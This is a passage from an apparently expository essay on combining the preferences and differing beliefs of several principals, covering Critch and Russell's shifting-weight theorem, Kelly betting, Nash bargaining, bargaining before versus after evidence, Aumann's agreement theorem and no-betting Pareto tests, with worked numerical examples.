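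Critch also warns that owners may lie, for instance by exaggerating their fallbacks to get a larger weight. Exaggerating their beliefs can also benefit them. Suppose Alice's starting weight is 17%. If she truthfully reports that she is 90% sure the cake is red, and it is, her share of the weight rises to about 65% and the robot splits the cake. If she claims to be 99% sure, her share rises to just over two-thirds and she gets the whole cake. By her true beliefs, the lie raises her expected utility from 18 to 27. The theorem assumes that the machine knows the owners' true beliefs and utilities, so it does not rule out such lies.

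### The rule in operation

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple machine of this kind. It moved one square at a time across a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery and 20% of moves would go astray.

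In one run, every move succeeded. The machine first headed for goal 2, but each success multiplied the relative weight of the owner who expected slips by 0.8. After eight successes, that weight had fallen to about 17% of its starting value, and the machine turned towards goal 1. In another run, the ice was slippery and the first move went astray. The owner who wanted goal 1 had considered that impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero at once. Under this rule, an owner who is certain of something and turns out to be wrong permanently loses all influence, because no later evidence can raise a weight of zero.

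Desai and colleagues worried that an owner who saw this happening might stop cooperating. So at each step, they simulated the rest of the run 100 times under the losing owner's own model to estimate what that owner would still expect to get. When every move succeeded, the losing owner's expectations stayed high until the machine turned, then dropped sharply. On slippery ice, they collapsed after the first move. The experiment confirms that a program can follow the rule, but it couldn't test whether owners would keep cooperating, because its owners were only sets of beliefs and goals with no option to quit.

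Economists had already found the same arithmetic in a simpler setting. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture, explains a model based on work that Lawrence Blume and David Easley published in 2006. In each period, a planner divides one unit of a good between two people. Their utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount. If λ is the first person's starting weight, and *L* is the probability that person gave to events so far divided by the probability the other gave, the first person receives the share

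λL / (1 − λ + λL).

This equals the probability that a Bayesian who initially gave the first person's model probability λ would now give it. If Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, Alice would get 90% of a red cake rather than all of it.

Over time, these shares can become extremely unequal. QuantEcon simulated 10,000 histories of 100 periods each, with equal starting weights. The first person's average final share rounded to 100% when their own beliefs were correct and to zero when the second person's were. In a third version, a fair coin decided in each period which of the two models would generate the next event. Both people were then wrong, but the first was less wrong and finished with an average share of 92%. If two people have different beliefs that are equally far from the truth, each person's share never stops swinging between almost nothing and almost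 everything.

A competitive market divides the good in the same way without a planner if people can trade claims on every possible future event before the first period. Each person's initial wealth then determines their starting weight. However, QuantEcon's market assumes that something forces everyone to deliver what they sold.

Sharing a risk in fixed proportions can be inefficient for a similar reason. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) describes a syndicate of three members who divide an uncertain payoff. Fixed proportions are optimal if the members consider the same scenarios and agree on how to weight them, but are not guaranteed to be optimal if their assessments differ.

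Critch and Russell's theorem covers much more than dividing a fixed quantity. It also applies when the machine's owners want quite different things, and when the machine's actions change both the world and what it observes next.

### Influence as a stake in a bet

Demski, in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, interprets the shifting weights as gambling by the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. If the chance of winning is *p*, and a winning stake comes back multiplied by *r*, the rule is to stake the fraction

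f = (p − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r).

If a winning bet on red doubles Alice's stake, she should stake 80% of her money under the rule. She ends up with 1.8 times what she had if the cake is red and 0.2 times if it is green. She could get the same result by betting all her money in proportion to her beliefs, with 90% on red and 10% on green.

Suppose Alice and Bob bet influence over the robot in this way, starting with 50 points each. Alice puts 45 on red and 5 on green, and Bob does the reverse. If the cake is red, they split the pot of 100 in proportion to their bets on red, so Alice ends up with 90 and Bob with 10. The theorem gives the same weights. This works in general if the odds match the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by how many points each holds.

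Demski finds this puzzling. According to *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, the best arguments for the Kelly criterion depend on the bettor having logarithmic utility. Alice does not value influence logarithmically. She gets the same half a cake with any share between one-third and two-thirds of the total, gains 10 if she goes above two-thirds, and loses 20 if she falls below one-third. A selfish bettor would think only about those thresholds, which the Kelly criterion ignores. Demski concludes that the bets make sense for the group but need not make sense for each member, and calls them altruistic.

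The cake example supports this if the owners treat their starting weights as property. Suppose Bob holds 80% of the influence and Alice 20%. With fixed weights, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour, for a utility of 30. If they make Kelly bets, a red cake raises Alice's share of the influence to 69%, so she gets the whole cake. She now expects a utility of 27 instead of 0, while Bob's expected utility falls from 30 to 27. The sum of their expected utilities, weighted by starting influence, rises from 24 to 27, but Bob would be better off refusing to bet.

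If the owners start from an even split of influence, both expect to gain by switching to the bet on the cake's colour, even if they are selfish. Bob gets no benefit from holding influence, only from what the robot does. The 10 points he has left after a red cake reflect how unlikely he thought a red cake was, and so how badly he was willing to do if one appeared. Selfish owners would bargain over the plan as a whole, and the starting weights are a way to describe the plan they choose.

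More cautious bets would change the weights less but could lose some of the gain. If Alice and Bob started with equal influence and each staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, a red cake would raise Alice's share from 50% to 60%. That is below two-thirds, so the robot would split the cake, and both would expect 20 instead of 27.

### Can a weighted sum be fair?

Some critics object to merging several agents' goals into one sum at all, because a sum does not account for fairness. Suppose that Alice and Bob already know the colour of the cake, and that the robot cannot cut it. With equal weights, giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin all score 15. The owners may well prefer the coin toss because it is fair, but the robot is indifferent. If Alice's weight were slightly higher, the robot would give her the cake every time. An expected-utility maximiser can never strictly prefer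 a lottery to every one of its possible prizes, so no choice of weights would make the robot strictly prefer the coin toss.

Defenders reply that fairness cannot justify choosing a plan that is not Pareto-optimal, since the owners would have to turn down an improvement that nobody opposes. The coin toss, which gives each owner an expected 15, is Pareto-optimal, so Alice and Bob can tell the robot in advance to break the tie with a coin. More often, several compromises are available, and they can choose weights that lead to one they both consider fair. If an owner cares about fairness for its own sake, the owner's utility function can include that concern, provided the outcomes it ranks include how the decision was made.

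I think this reply rebuts the claim that a sum rules out fairness, but it assumes that the owners can foresee every situation and trust whoever runs the machine.

The coin toss in the example works only because Alice and Bob thought of it beforehand. If Bob runs the machine, he may also stop counting Alice's utility when it suits him. Owners who expect this may prefer to keep a separate say over some decisions, even if those decisions sometimes conflict. Voters similarly accept the inefficiency of elections to avoid giving one person all the power.

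Critch raises a different worry about fairness, about how the weights shift. He told Filan that the theorem exposes a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and that he does not regard it as a recommendation. The case for efficiency is that negotiators often do not know one another's fallback options, so any improvement they leave unused might have kept someone from walking away.

But people may find an efficient plan attractive partly because they are mistaken. Critch imagined agreeing to record the interview because he wrongly believed that the recording software would protect his privacy, while Filan knew that it would not. A machine that ran for years could settle a small bet like this at every step, and an owner with inaccurate beliefs would keep losing influence. Critch feared that people might adopt the formula because it looked good to all of them at the start, and that some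 would end up badly hurt. He wanted owners to share more information first and favoured adding some fairness constraint, but said he did not know what the right balance was.

One possible constraint is a minimum weight for each owner. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a minimum of 10% changes nothing, because the loser of the bet keeps exactly that much. A minimum of 35% restores the even split and leaves each of them 7 worse off by their own estimates. Over a long series of decisions, however, even the 10% minimum would stop an owner who predicts poorly from losing all influence.

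## Agreeing before or after the evidence arrives

In Critch and Russell's setting, the owners agree on a policy before their machine observes anything. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) shows that waiting to negotiate until the evidence is in can leave a group worse off whichever of its members is right, even if they all want the same thing. Many groups wait because they hope the evidence will settle the argument.

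In Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's model, a group of experts must choose a treatment, which could be a drug, a law or any other policy. The experts value every outcome identically and know one another's probabilities, but they start with different priors about which theory of the world is true. A public data set then arrives. The experts agree on how likely each theory makes each possible result, so they differ only in their priors. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo have in mind disputes like the one over capital punishment, where models that differ only in plausible statistical assumptions give estimates ranging from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lives lost.

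The experts can bargain ex ante over a rule that assigns a treatment to each possible data set, or at the interim stage, once they have seen the data, over a single treatment. In either case, if they fail to agree, the status quo continues.

### The Nash bargaining solution

To predict what the experts will agree on, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo use the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains,

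(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ),

where Uᵢ is what agent *i* expects from the agreement and dᵢ is what it expects from its fallback.

Suppose the two firms' agents, A and B, run their project and agree that A will pay B an amount *t* if demand is low. A gains 0.6 − 0.1*t* over its safe job and B gains 0.4*t* − 0.6. The product of these gains is largest at *t* = 3.75, halfway between the least B would accept and the most A would pay. A then gains 0.225 and B gains 0.9, each half of the most that agent could gain from a payment acceptable to both. Changing the units of B's utility would multiply the product by the same factor for every option and leave the choice unchanged, so choosing the payment this way doesn't require comparing A's welfare with B's.

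When the agents share one utility function, the solution has a second description. The group acts like a single planner who maximises expected utility using an average of the experts' beliefs,

π(θ) = m₁p₁(θ) + … + mₙpₙ(θ),

where pᵢ(θ) is the probability expert *i* gives to theory θ, and the weights add up to 1. Each weight mᵢ is proportional to 1/(Uᵢ − dᵢ), so the expert who expects least from the deal has the most weight. The reason lies in the product. Raising one expert's gain from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it, whereas raising another's from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only a quarter. An expert who expects to gain 0.1 therefore has four times the weight of one who expects 0.4, which makes the group cautious.

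This planner is odd because its beliefs depend on the deal it is considering. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) objects that the Nash solution can strictly prefer a coin toss to both of the options the coin decides between, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. For example, if Alice and Bob have a cake they cannot cut, giving it to either of them makes the Nash product zero, while tossing a coin makes it 15 × 15 = 225. People who found a weighted sum unfair wanted this preference, so the objection matters only to someone who wants the group to behave like one rational agent. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo add that options can be mixed without chance, since a health service could give each treatment to a share of its patients.

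### A hard choice

In Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's main example, which they call "hard choices", two new medical procedures could replace the current one. In a version with numbers added, the right new procedure would yield 1, the wrong one −2, and keeping the current procedure 0. Expert 1 is 90% sure that procedure 1 is right, and expert 2 is 90% sure that procedure 2 is.

Without further evidence, the experts can't agree on a new procedure. Expert 1 expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from procedure 1, but expert 2 expects −1.7 from it, and these values are reversed for procedure 2. Each expects −0.5 from choosing by coin toss, so they keep the current procedure.

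Now suppose they can run a test that points to the right procedure 70% of the time. A result favouring procedure 1 is about 2.33 times (0.7/0.3) as likely if procedure 1 is right as if procedure 2 is. This number is the likelihood ratio.

If the experts bargain before the test, their positions are symmetrical, so the planner weights them equally and starts at 50% for each procedure. A mistake loses twice as much as a success gains, so the planner adopts a procedure once the odds in its favour exceed 2 to 1, and one test result is enough to raise them above that. The experts therefore agree to adopt whichever procedure the test favours, which yields 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average, whichever procedure is right.

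If the experts bargain after the test and it favours procedure 1, expert 2's odds on that procedure rise from 1:9 to 7:27, a probability of about 21%. Expert 2 still expects −1.38 from procedure 1 and refuses it. To reach odds of 2:1, expert 2 would need a likelihood ratio of 18. The likelihood ratios of independent results multiply, so three results in favour give 12.7 and four give 29.6. The group therefore leaves the current procedure only when results for one procedure outnumber results for the other by at least four. After a single test, it always keeps the current procedure and gets 0.

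| Number of tests | Average payoff, rule agreed in advance | Average payoff, bargaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With enough tests, agreeing in advance and bargaining afterwards lead to much the same result, because even an expert who starts out 90% sure of the wrong answer eventually gives it up. Dogmatic experts, who are 100% sure, never change their minds, so if they bargain afterwards they keep the status quo however strong the evidence. Yet they would readily agree to the advance rule, since each is certain which procedure is right and expects the test to support it more often than not.

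Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2022), in an online appendix to the same paper, describe the advance rule as a bet. Each expert thinks there is a 66% chance that the test will favour the procedure that expert prefers. The bet resembles Alice and Bob's on the colour of their cake, except that the experts share the result of whatever they choose, while Bob gets no cake if Alice wins. Under either theory, the rule gives both experts a better average result than the status quo, so an outsider who thought both experts' probabilities foolish could still recommend it.

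### How far the result extends

The experts in this example can only adopt or reject a procedure, so a single refusal blocks it. Many decisions allow finer adjustments, and a group that bargains after the evidence arrives will then respond to it, but too weakly. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove this for cases where there are just two theories, at least two experts disagree, some possible result favours one theory over the other, and the available pairs of payoffs form a strictly convex set with a smooth edge. The last condition means roughly that the experts can adjust the treatment in small steps, and that each further step towards doing well under one theory brings a larger loss under the other.

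Suppose a treatment can yield *x* if theory 1 is true and *y* if theory 2 is, for any *x* and *y* with *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1, and that the status quo yields 0. The experts and the test are the same as before, and the result favours theory 1. Under the advance rule, the experts choose a treatment that yields 0.919 if theory 1 is true and 0.394 if theory 2 is. If they bargain after seeing the result, they choose one that yields 0.776 and 0.631, which hedges much more. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call this under-reaction to the evidence "inertia".

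Inertia does not make later bargaining safer here. Averaged over the test's possible results, the advance rule yields 0.762 and later bargaining yields 0.732, whichever theory is true. Statisticians call a rule inadmissible if another rule would do at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that, under the same four conditions, later bargaining is always inadmissible and some other rule does better in both states. Their proof does not establish the size of the loss, which is only about 4% with this menu of treatments.

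A weaker result holds for more than two theories, given two experts, again a smooth menu of treatments, and some technical conditions. If the experts disagree enough about how likely the various findings are, some advance rule is better by both experts' priors than interim bargaining, though not necessarily in every state. This can fail when the data are so powerful that the experts end up nearly agreeing.

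All of these proofs require a shared utility function. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo suspect that the results survive when the agents also want different things, but have not proved it. The example of Alice and Bob suggests that part of the result may not carry over. If they wait until they have seen the cake, the Nash solution is to split it evenly, which by their own priors is worse for both than the bet. But whatever the colour, no plan could have given both of them more than an even split, so waiting makes them both worse off only according to their conflicting estimates.

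### Why the order matters

Whether the experts agree before or after the evidence arrives, they see the same data and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the group weights their views differently. Under the advance rule, the weights follow predictive accuracy, as they do in Critch and Russell's theorem. In the example with the smooth menu, expert 1 gave the observed result a 66% chance and expert 2 gave it 34%, so these are their weights, and the planner's probability for theory 1 rises to 70%. In later bargaining, the weights depend on what each expert now expects to gain. Expert 1, encouraged by the result, expects 0.77 and expert 2 expects 0.66, so expert 2 gets 54% of the weight, and the planner's probability for theory 1 is only 55%.

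Simple averaging has a similar problem. If the experts average their initial probabilities of 90% and 10% for theory 1, they get 50%, and the test result raises it to 70%. If each updates first, to 95% and 21%, the average is 58%. As *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains, a geometric average avoids this. Multiplying the experts' odds and taking the square root gives 70% whether the experts average before or after updating. But for any average other than an arithmetic one, there is some alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate.

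*Consensus in Motion* (2025) holds that good group reasoning must give the same result whether the agents combine their beliefs before or after updating on the evidence, a requirement it calls dynamic rationality. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, doubts that this is always desirable. In Yang's example, one expert thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, and another is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak. The first expert is now certain that it is mild, so an equal average of their updated beliefs makes mild and severe equally likely. But the first expert deserves less trust, having thought any outbreak improbable. Averaging before updating allows for this, and puts the chance of a mild outbreak at 1 in 11. Yang also proves that any method that always gives the same answer in both orders and meets two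 conditions about respecting unanimous opinion must adopt one expert's beliefs.

So a group that updates first can lose track of who predicted well. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's experts don't, because they all know one another's priors. Expert 1 could point out that the test went as expert 1 expected. But expert 2 has already taken the result into account and still thinks procedure 1 is a mistake, so this gives expert 2 no reason to concede.

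### Waiting for the evidence, or avoiding it

How a group will decide later also affects whether it gathers evidence. A single test is worth 0.1 to each medical expert if they have agreed to follow its result, and nothing if they will bargain afterwards.

Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, study this choice for voters who have different payoffs but the same priors. In their example, a new policy gives Jane 6 in a good state and −1 in a bad one, with both states equally likely. If Jane decided alone, learning the state would be worth 0.5 to her. If two other voters would adopt the policy even in the bad state, the information is worth nothing to her, because they would outvote her in that state. If the others would block the policy without information, but in each state one of them would side with Jane, it is worth 3. In general, people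 want their group to learn more when they expect the group to disagree with them without the information and agree with them with it. An experiment with Colombian students, each voting alongside two computerised players, supported this when the information would have changed the student's own preferred policy, but was inconclusive otherwise.

*Collective Sampling* (2023) finds that groups learn too little if any one member can end an inquiry, and that they may learn too much if all members must agree to end it.

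Agents who expect evidence may also put off a settlement they could reach today. The economist Muhamet Yildiz has studied such delays between bargainers with different priors. His *Bargaining with Optimism* (2010) starts with a lawsuit. Suppose the plaintiff would receive 100 for winning and each side's trial costs are 10. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 80%, while the defendant puts it at 50%. The plaintiff then expects to gain 70 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 60, so no settlement satisfies both, even though settling would save them 20 in combined costs.

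*Bargaining without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows that such optimism is not enough to explain delay. In its model, players who know that their optimism will last long enough agree immediately. Suppose two players must divide a dollar that loses 30% of its value each day. If tomorrow is the last day, and each is certain of making the final take-it-or-leave-it offer, each expects the whole dollar tomorrow, which is worth 0.70 today. They cannot both have that much now, so they wait. Now suppose bargaining can last two days longer and both will stay just as confident. They know that if they fail to settle tomorrow, they will hold out until the last day, when the dollar will be worth 0.49 in tomorrow's terms. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer must therefore leave the other player 0.49 and can keep only 0.51. That is worth 0.36 today, and both can have that much now, so they settle at once.

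The prospect of new evidence can delay agreement. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz lets the players learn from experience how often each gets to make the offers. If both expect to have the stronger position, each also expects events to convince the other, so both wait. They know from the start when they will settle, and if they are patient enough, that date can be arbitrarily far away. They settle when learning has slowed so much that neither hopes to persuade the other, which happens well before their beliefs converge. Yildiz's later review puts the possible loss at about 17% of what they are dividing.

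A contract that depends on the evidence can let such players agree before the evidence arrives, because each can sign while expecting to be proved right. The review describes "high-low" contracts, in which litigants go to trial but agree beforehand on one payment if the defendant is found liable and a smaller one if not. In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, Yildiz shows that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if the agents can arrange every Pareto-optimal allocation throughout the bargaining.

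### The case for waiting

That condition is hard to meet. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo regard ex ante bargaining as an ideal, and accept that experts may find it daunting or impossible to plan for every data set they might see. A simple rule can sometimes cover a very large number of data sets. Twenty tests can come out in more than a million different sequences, but the medical experts' rule needs only the number that favour each procedure. Results that nobody has imagined, such as a side effect that neither theory covers, are harder to plan for because the experts have not agreed on what they would imply. Contracts written by language models would also leave some results out. Agents could fix a rule for the results they foresee and bargain over the rest, though they might then disagree about whether a particular result was one they had foreseen.

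Setting rules in advance is practical in some fields. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo point to pre-analysis plans, which commit researchers to a method before they see their data and which government agencies and journals increasingly enforce.

Enforcement matters because agents may try to renegotiate the rule. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, consider agents who share a prior but keep their fallbacks secret. If a rule rewards an agent for claiming a good fallback, it must sometimes end in no deal, or every agent would make the claim. When there is no deal, both agents would rather renegotiate. If they foresee this, they may reject the rule from the start.

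The medical experts' rule avoids that flaw because it never picks a treatment that both experts would want to exchange for another. But one expert alone can still want to back out. After a test that favours procedure 1, expert 2 expects −1.38 from going ahead and would block it if the rule allowed.

Side payments, which Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's model leaves out, would add a second threat to the experts' plan. Expert 2 would pay up to 1.38 to keep the current procedure, and expert 1, who expects only 0.86 from the new one, would accept a payment of 1 to drop it. The experts might even welcome this if they foresaw it, because each thinks there is a 66% chance of receiving the payment and a 34% chance of making it. Each therefore expects to gain 0.32, more than three times what the rule itself offers. But they would always keep the current procedure, and their plan would become only a bet on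 the test.

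## Whether a deal that rests on disagreement is worth making

Both medical experts would prefer a mere bet on the test to a rule that acts on its result. The case for joint plans among agents with different beliefs has rested on preferences like these. It needs two premises, and critics have attacked both. The first is that rational agents can know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If they can't, their disagreement is an error that they should correct before making a deal. The second is that a plan is good if every agent prefers it by its own beliefs.

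### Can rational agents go on disagreeing?

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that honest, rational Bayesian agents with common priors never "agree to disagree". If their opinions on a topic are common knowledge, the opinions must be equal. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the opinions, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises Aumann's result this way in ECCC's *Reports tagged with common priors*, an index of research papers.

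Suppose it is common knowledge that A puts the probability of high demand at 90% and B puts it at 60%. Let E be everything the two commonly know. A may also have private evidence, but any evidence A might have must leave A at 90%, or B could not be sure of the figure. Averaging over all the evidence A might have therefore gives 90%, so A's prior updated on E alone also gives 90%. By the same reasoning, B's prior updated on E alone gives 60%. A single prior updated on E can give only one answer, so A and B must have different priors, unless one of them has made a mistake.

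The theorem does not settle whether rational agents can have different priors. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, think they can. They note that nobody can determine the probability of a war in the Middle East next year the way one can for three tosses of a fair coin, and they take the huge volume of trading in financial markets as a sign that traders' beliefs differ.

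Demski's fable *The Bayesian Tyrant* contains an argument on the other side. In it, the Fool makes a living by carrying bets between two gambling houses whose odds differ. A bookmaker can do the same to any group without a common prior. Suppose the bookmaker sells A a ticket for 0.85 that pays 1 if demand is high, and buys an identical ticket from B for 0.65. A and B each expect to gain 0.05. The bookmaker passes any payout from B to A and keeps 0.20 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they normally use it to show that one agent's probabilities are inconsistent.

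The obvious reply is that only the pair is certain to lose, not A or B individually, and A need not care about B's losses. Taken literally, the argument implies that a sensible person is wrong to bet whenever someone else will accept any bet at any odds. A bookmaker can always combine the two people's bets to make a sure profit, but the sensible person has done nothing wrong.

Demski argues that agents who sometimes need to cooperate should care about losing money to bookmakers as a group, because it weakens their coalition. A and B could instead make the bet with each other and keep the bookmaker's cut. Once they have made every bet both want, they behave as if they had a common prior.

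Suppose each agent now has logarithmic utility and 1 to bet with. At odds that imply a 75% chance of high demand, both do best with a bet in which B pays A 0.2 if demand is high and A pays B 0.6 if it is low. A then has 1.2 if demand is high and 0.4 if it is low, while B has 0.8 or 1.6. A still thinks high demand is 90% likely, but it would already be richer in that case, so extra money would matter less to it. It would now pay only 0.75 for another small ticket on high demand. B would pay the same, so the bookmaker can no longer profit by buying from one and selling to the other.

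This supports the common prior assumption less than it may seem to, because the bet changed A's and B's holdings without bringing their beliefs any closer together. The bookmaker gives them a reason to adopt a joint plan, as Critch and Russell's owners do, but doesn't show that either has the wrong prior.

A weaker assumption is that rational agents may start with different priors but will agree once they learn what those priors are. If B has reason to think A is an excellent judge of markets, B should treat A's prior as evidence and move towards it. That seems right, but B may have already considered A's judgment and still see no reason to change its own prior.

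### The cost of reaching agreement

Even if long enough discussion would bring agents together, they may have to act first. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long people and AI systems would take to coordinate. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), *N* agents exchange messages about *M* questions until their estimates are within ε of one another, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Each question depends on which of *D* possible states the world is in. Up to a constant factor, Nayebi's method needs at most

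MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. The second term is the cost of agreeing once the agents have a common prior, and it does not depend on *D*. The first is the cost of arriving at one. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and every further fact doubles that number.

Nayebi also proves that some of this cost is unavoidable for one broad class of methods. In these, the agents first construct a common prior, and each bit of a message can shift the relevant odds only by a limited factor. In the worst case, such agents must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

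MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart their priors are. For two agents with one prior each, ν is the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each state, so for A and B it is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Agents with limited computing power may fare far worse. Suppose two such agents share a prior and want only a 50% chance of coming within 0.5 of each other on one question. If their messages must be hard to distinguish from those of perfect reasoners, Nayebi's formula gives more computing steps than there are atoms in the universe. That is an upper bound for one method, so a better method might need far fewer.

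Nayebi's result that agreement is always possible eventually relies on a step that does not hold for A and B. The step is that while two agents disagree, some message will eventually surprise one of them and let it rule out a possibility. But A and B have pooled their reports and know each other's probabilities, so neither has anything surprising left to announce. The premise that rational agents may go on disagreeing therefore still holds, at least for agents with a deadline. A joint plan only requires them to agree on an action, which they can do without agreeing on the facts, as Nayebi also allows.

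### Agreement for opposite reasons

The fact that everyone prefers a plan may not make it good. The economist Philippe Mongin called agreement "spurious" when it rests on beliefs that contradict one another. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) gives the example of citizens who all want their state to leave a larger union. Some want the state to be open to the world and believe independence will open it up, while the others want it to be isolated and believe independence will isolate it. Whether independence opens the state or isolates it, one group will have supported a change that brings the opposite of what it wanted.

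Gilboa and colleagues compare two exchanges that are mathematically identical. In one, two people each own an apple and a banana, and they swap because one prefers apples and the other bananas. In the other, two people who each have one dollar bet it on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the probability is 2/3 and the other thinks it is 1/3. Although nobody can be wrong about which fruit they prefer, the two probabilities cannot both be right, and after a year one of the bettors will have nothing.

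Approving only deals between agents who agree would be too strict. In another of their examples, the founder of a start-up thinks it has a 90% chance of making $10 million, but is unwilling to risk the $1 million it needs. An investor thinks the chance is only 30% but will provide the money in return for half the profit. The investor expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Despite their disagreement, the deal would also suit both if they agreed that the chance was 90%, because its purpose is to move the risk to someone willing to bear it.

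### The no-betting test

Gilboa and colleagues turn this observation into a test. A plan *f* passes as an improvement on *g* if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if there is also some single set of probabilities p₀ for which

Σₛ p₀(s) · uᵢ(f, s) > Σₛ p₀(s) · uᵢ(g, s)

for every affected agent *i*. Nobody has to hold the beliefs p₀. It is enough that one shared view of the world could make the plan good for everyone.

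Alice and Bob's bet on the cake fails because each gains from it only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning, and they cannot both be that sure if they share the same probability of red.

A and B's project passes because both expect to gain from it at any shared probability of high demand above 5/6, such as A's own 90%. If that probability is *p* and A promises to pay 2 when demand is low, A expects 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 3 from its safe job when *p* is above 5/6. B expects 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 3 when *p* is above 1/2. The medical experts' rule, without side payments, passes at any shared probability because its average payoff is 0.1 whichever procedure is right.

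If the agents' holdings were certain beforehand and none of them likes risk for its own sake, no pure bet can give every bettor a gain in expected utility under the same probabilities. Each bettor would have to expect more money, but a bet only moves money between them, so they cannot all expect more.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove that whenever agents accept a deal that no shared belief could justify, a bookmaker can design a profitable bet for at least some of them without knowing their probabilities. For example, a bookmaker who sees Alice and Bob accept the cake bet, and knows their utilities, can infer that Alice thinks red is more than 2/3 likely and Bob thinks it is less than 1/3 likely. The bookmaker can then sell Alice a small ticket on red for 0.60, buy one from Bob for 0.40, and keep the difference. By contrast, a bookmaker who sees A and B sign up for the project learns only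 that A's probability is above 5/6 and B's is above 1/2, which could be true even if they agreed.

The option the agents like best can fail the test. A and B would both rather keep their safe jobs and bet on demand than run the project, but the bet fails the test and the project passes. This looks right to anyone who owns equal shares in both firms, because the bet leaves their total the same whether demand is high or low, while the project might increase it.

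But the test also allows a lot of betting if the agents combine it with something productive. Suppose A and B run the project, and B pays A 1 if demand is high and A pays B 5 if it is low. A expects 4.0 and B expects 3.8, more than either expects from the original plan. The package passes for any shared probability of high demand between 80% and 100%, even though A loses 5 if demand is low. If they had signed the original plan first and proposed the larger payments later, the second step would have failed the test as a pure bet. Gilboa and colleagues accept that much depends on the starting point and the order of proposals.

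They also describe a loophole. Two people each have 2. An investment would leave the first with 3 and the second with 0 in one state, the first with 0 and the second with 3 in another, and both with 4 in a third. The first person is certain of the first state and the second is certain of the second, so the investment is effectively a bet. But it still passes the test, because both would expect to gain if they thought the third state likely, even though both are certain that it will not happen. Anyone drafting a contract could exploit this by adding a remote possibility in which everyone does very well.

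A stricter criterion, from Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong, closes the loophole. A plan passes only if it raises a weighted sum of the agents' utilities under every agent's beliefs. With equal weights, the project fails this test, because the two firms' combined expected utility from it is 7.2 by A's beliefs but only 4.8 by B's, compared with 6 from the safe jobs. Gilboa and colleagues prefer to consider all possible beliefs, because when two agents disagree, at least one is wrong and both may be.

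### Giving the group beliefs of its own

Another remedy is to construct a single set of beliefs for the group and use it to judge plans. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should be bound by its members' unanimous preference only when the options depend on events whose probabilities all the members agree on. They proved that a group that maximises expected utility and respects this condition must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted arithmetic average of their probabilities.

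Dietrich adds numbers to an earlier example of the problem, a duel between two gentlemen who are each 85% sure of winning. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, the second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and both value not fighting at 0. The first expects 0.1 from a duel and the second expects 0.85, so both want to fight. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second wins, and averaging their beliefs gives each outcome a probability of 50%. The group therefore expects −0.75 from the duel and rejects it. The no-betting test would allow it. Because the second gentleman does not mind losing, any shared probability between 5/6 and 1 that the first wins would make the duel good for both.

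Arithmetic averaging can give conflicting answers when new evidence arrives, as it did for the medical experts. Most of the second gentleman's confidence comes from a 70% probability that he has the better weapon. If both men learn that he doesn't, the first is 94% sure of winning and the second only 50%. The average probability that the first would win is then 72%, so the group expects −0.19 and would reject the duel. But if the group had updated its earlier averaged beliefs by Bayes' rule, it would have arrived at 83%, expected 0.08 and approved the duel.

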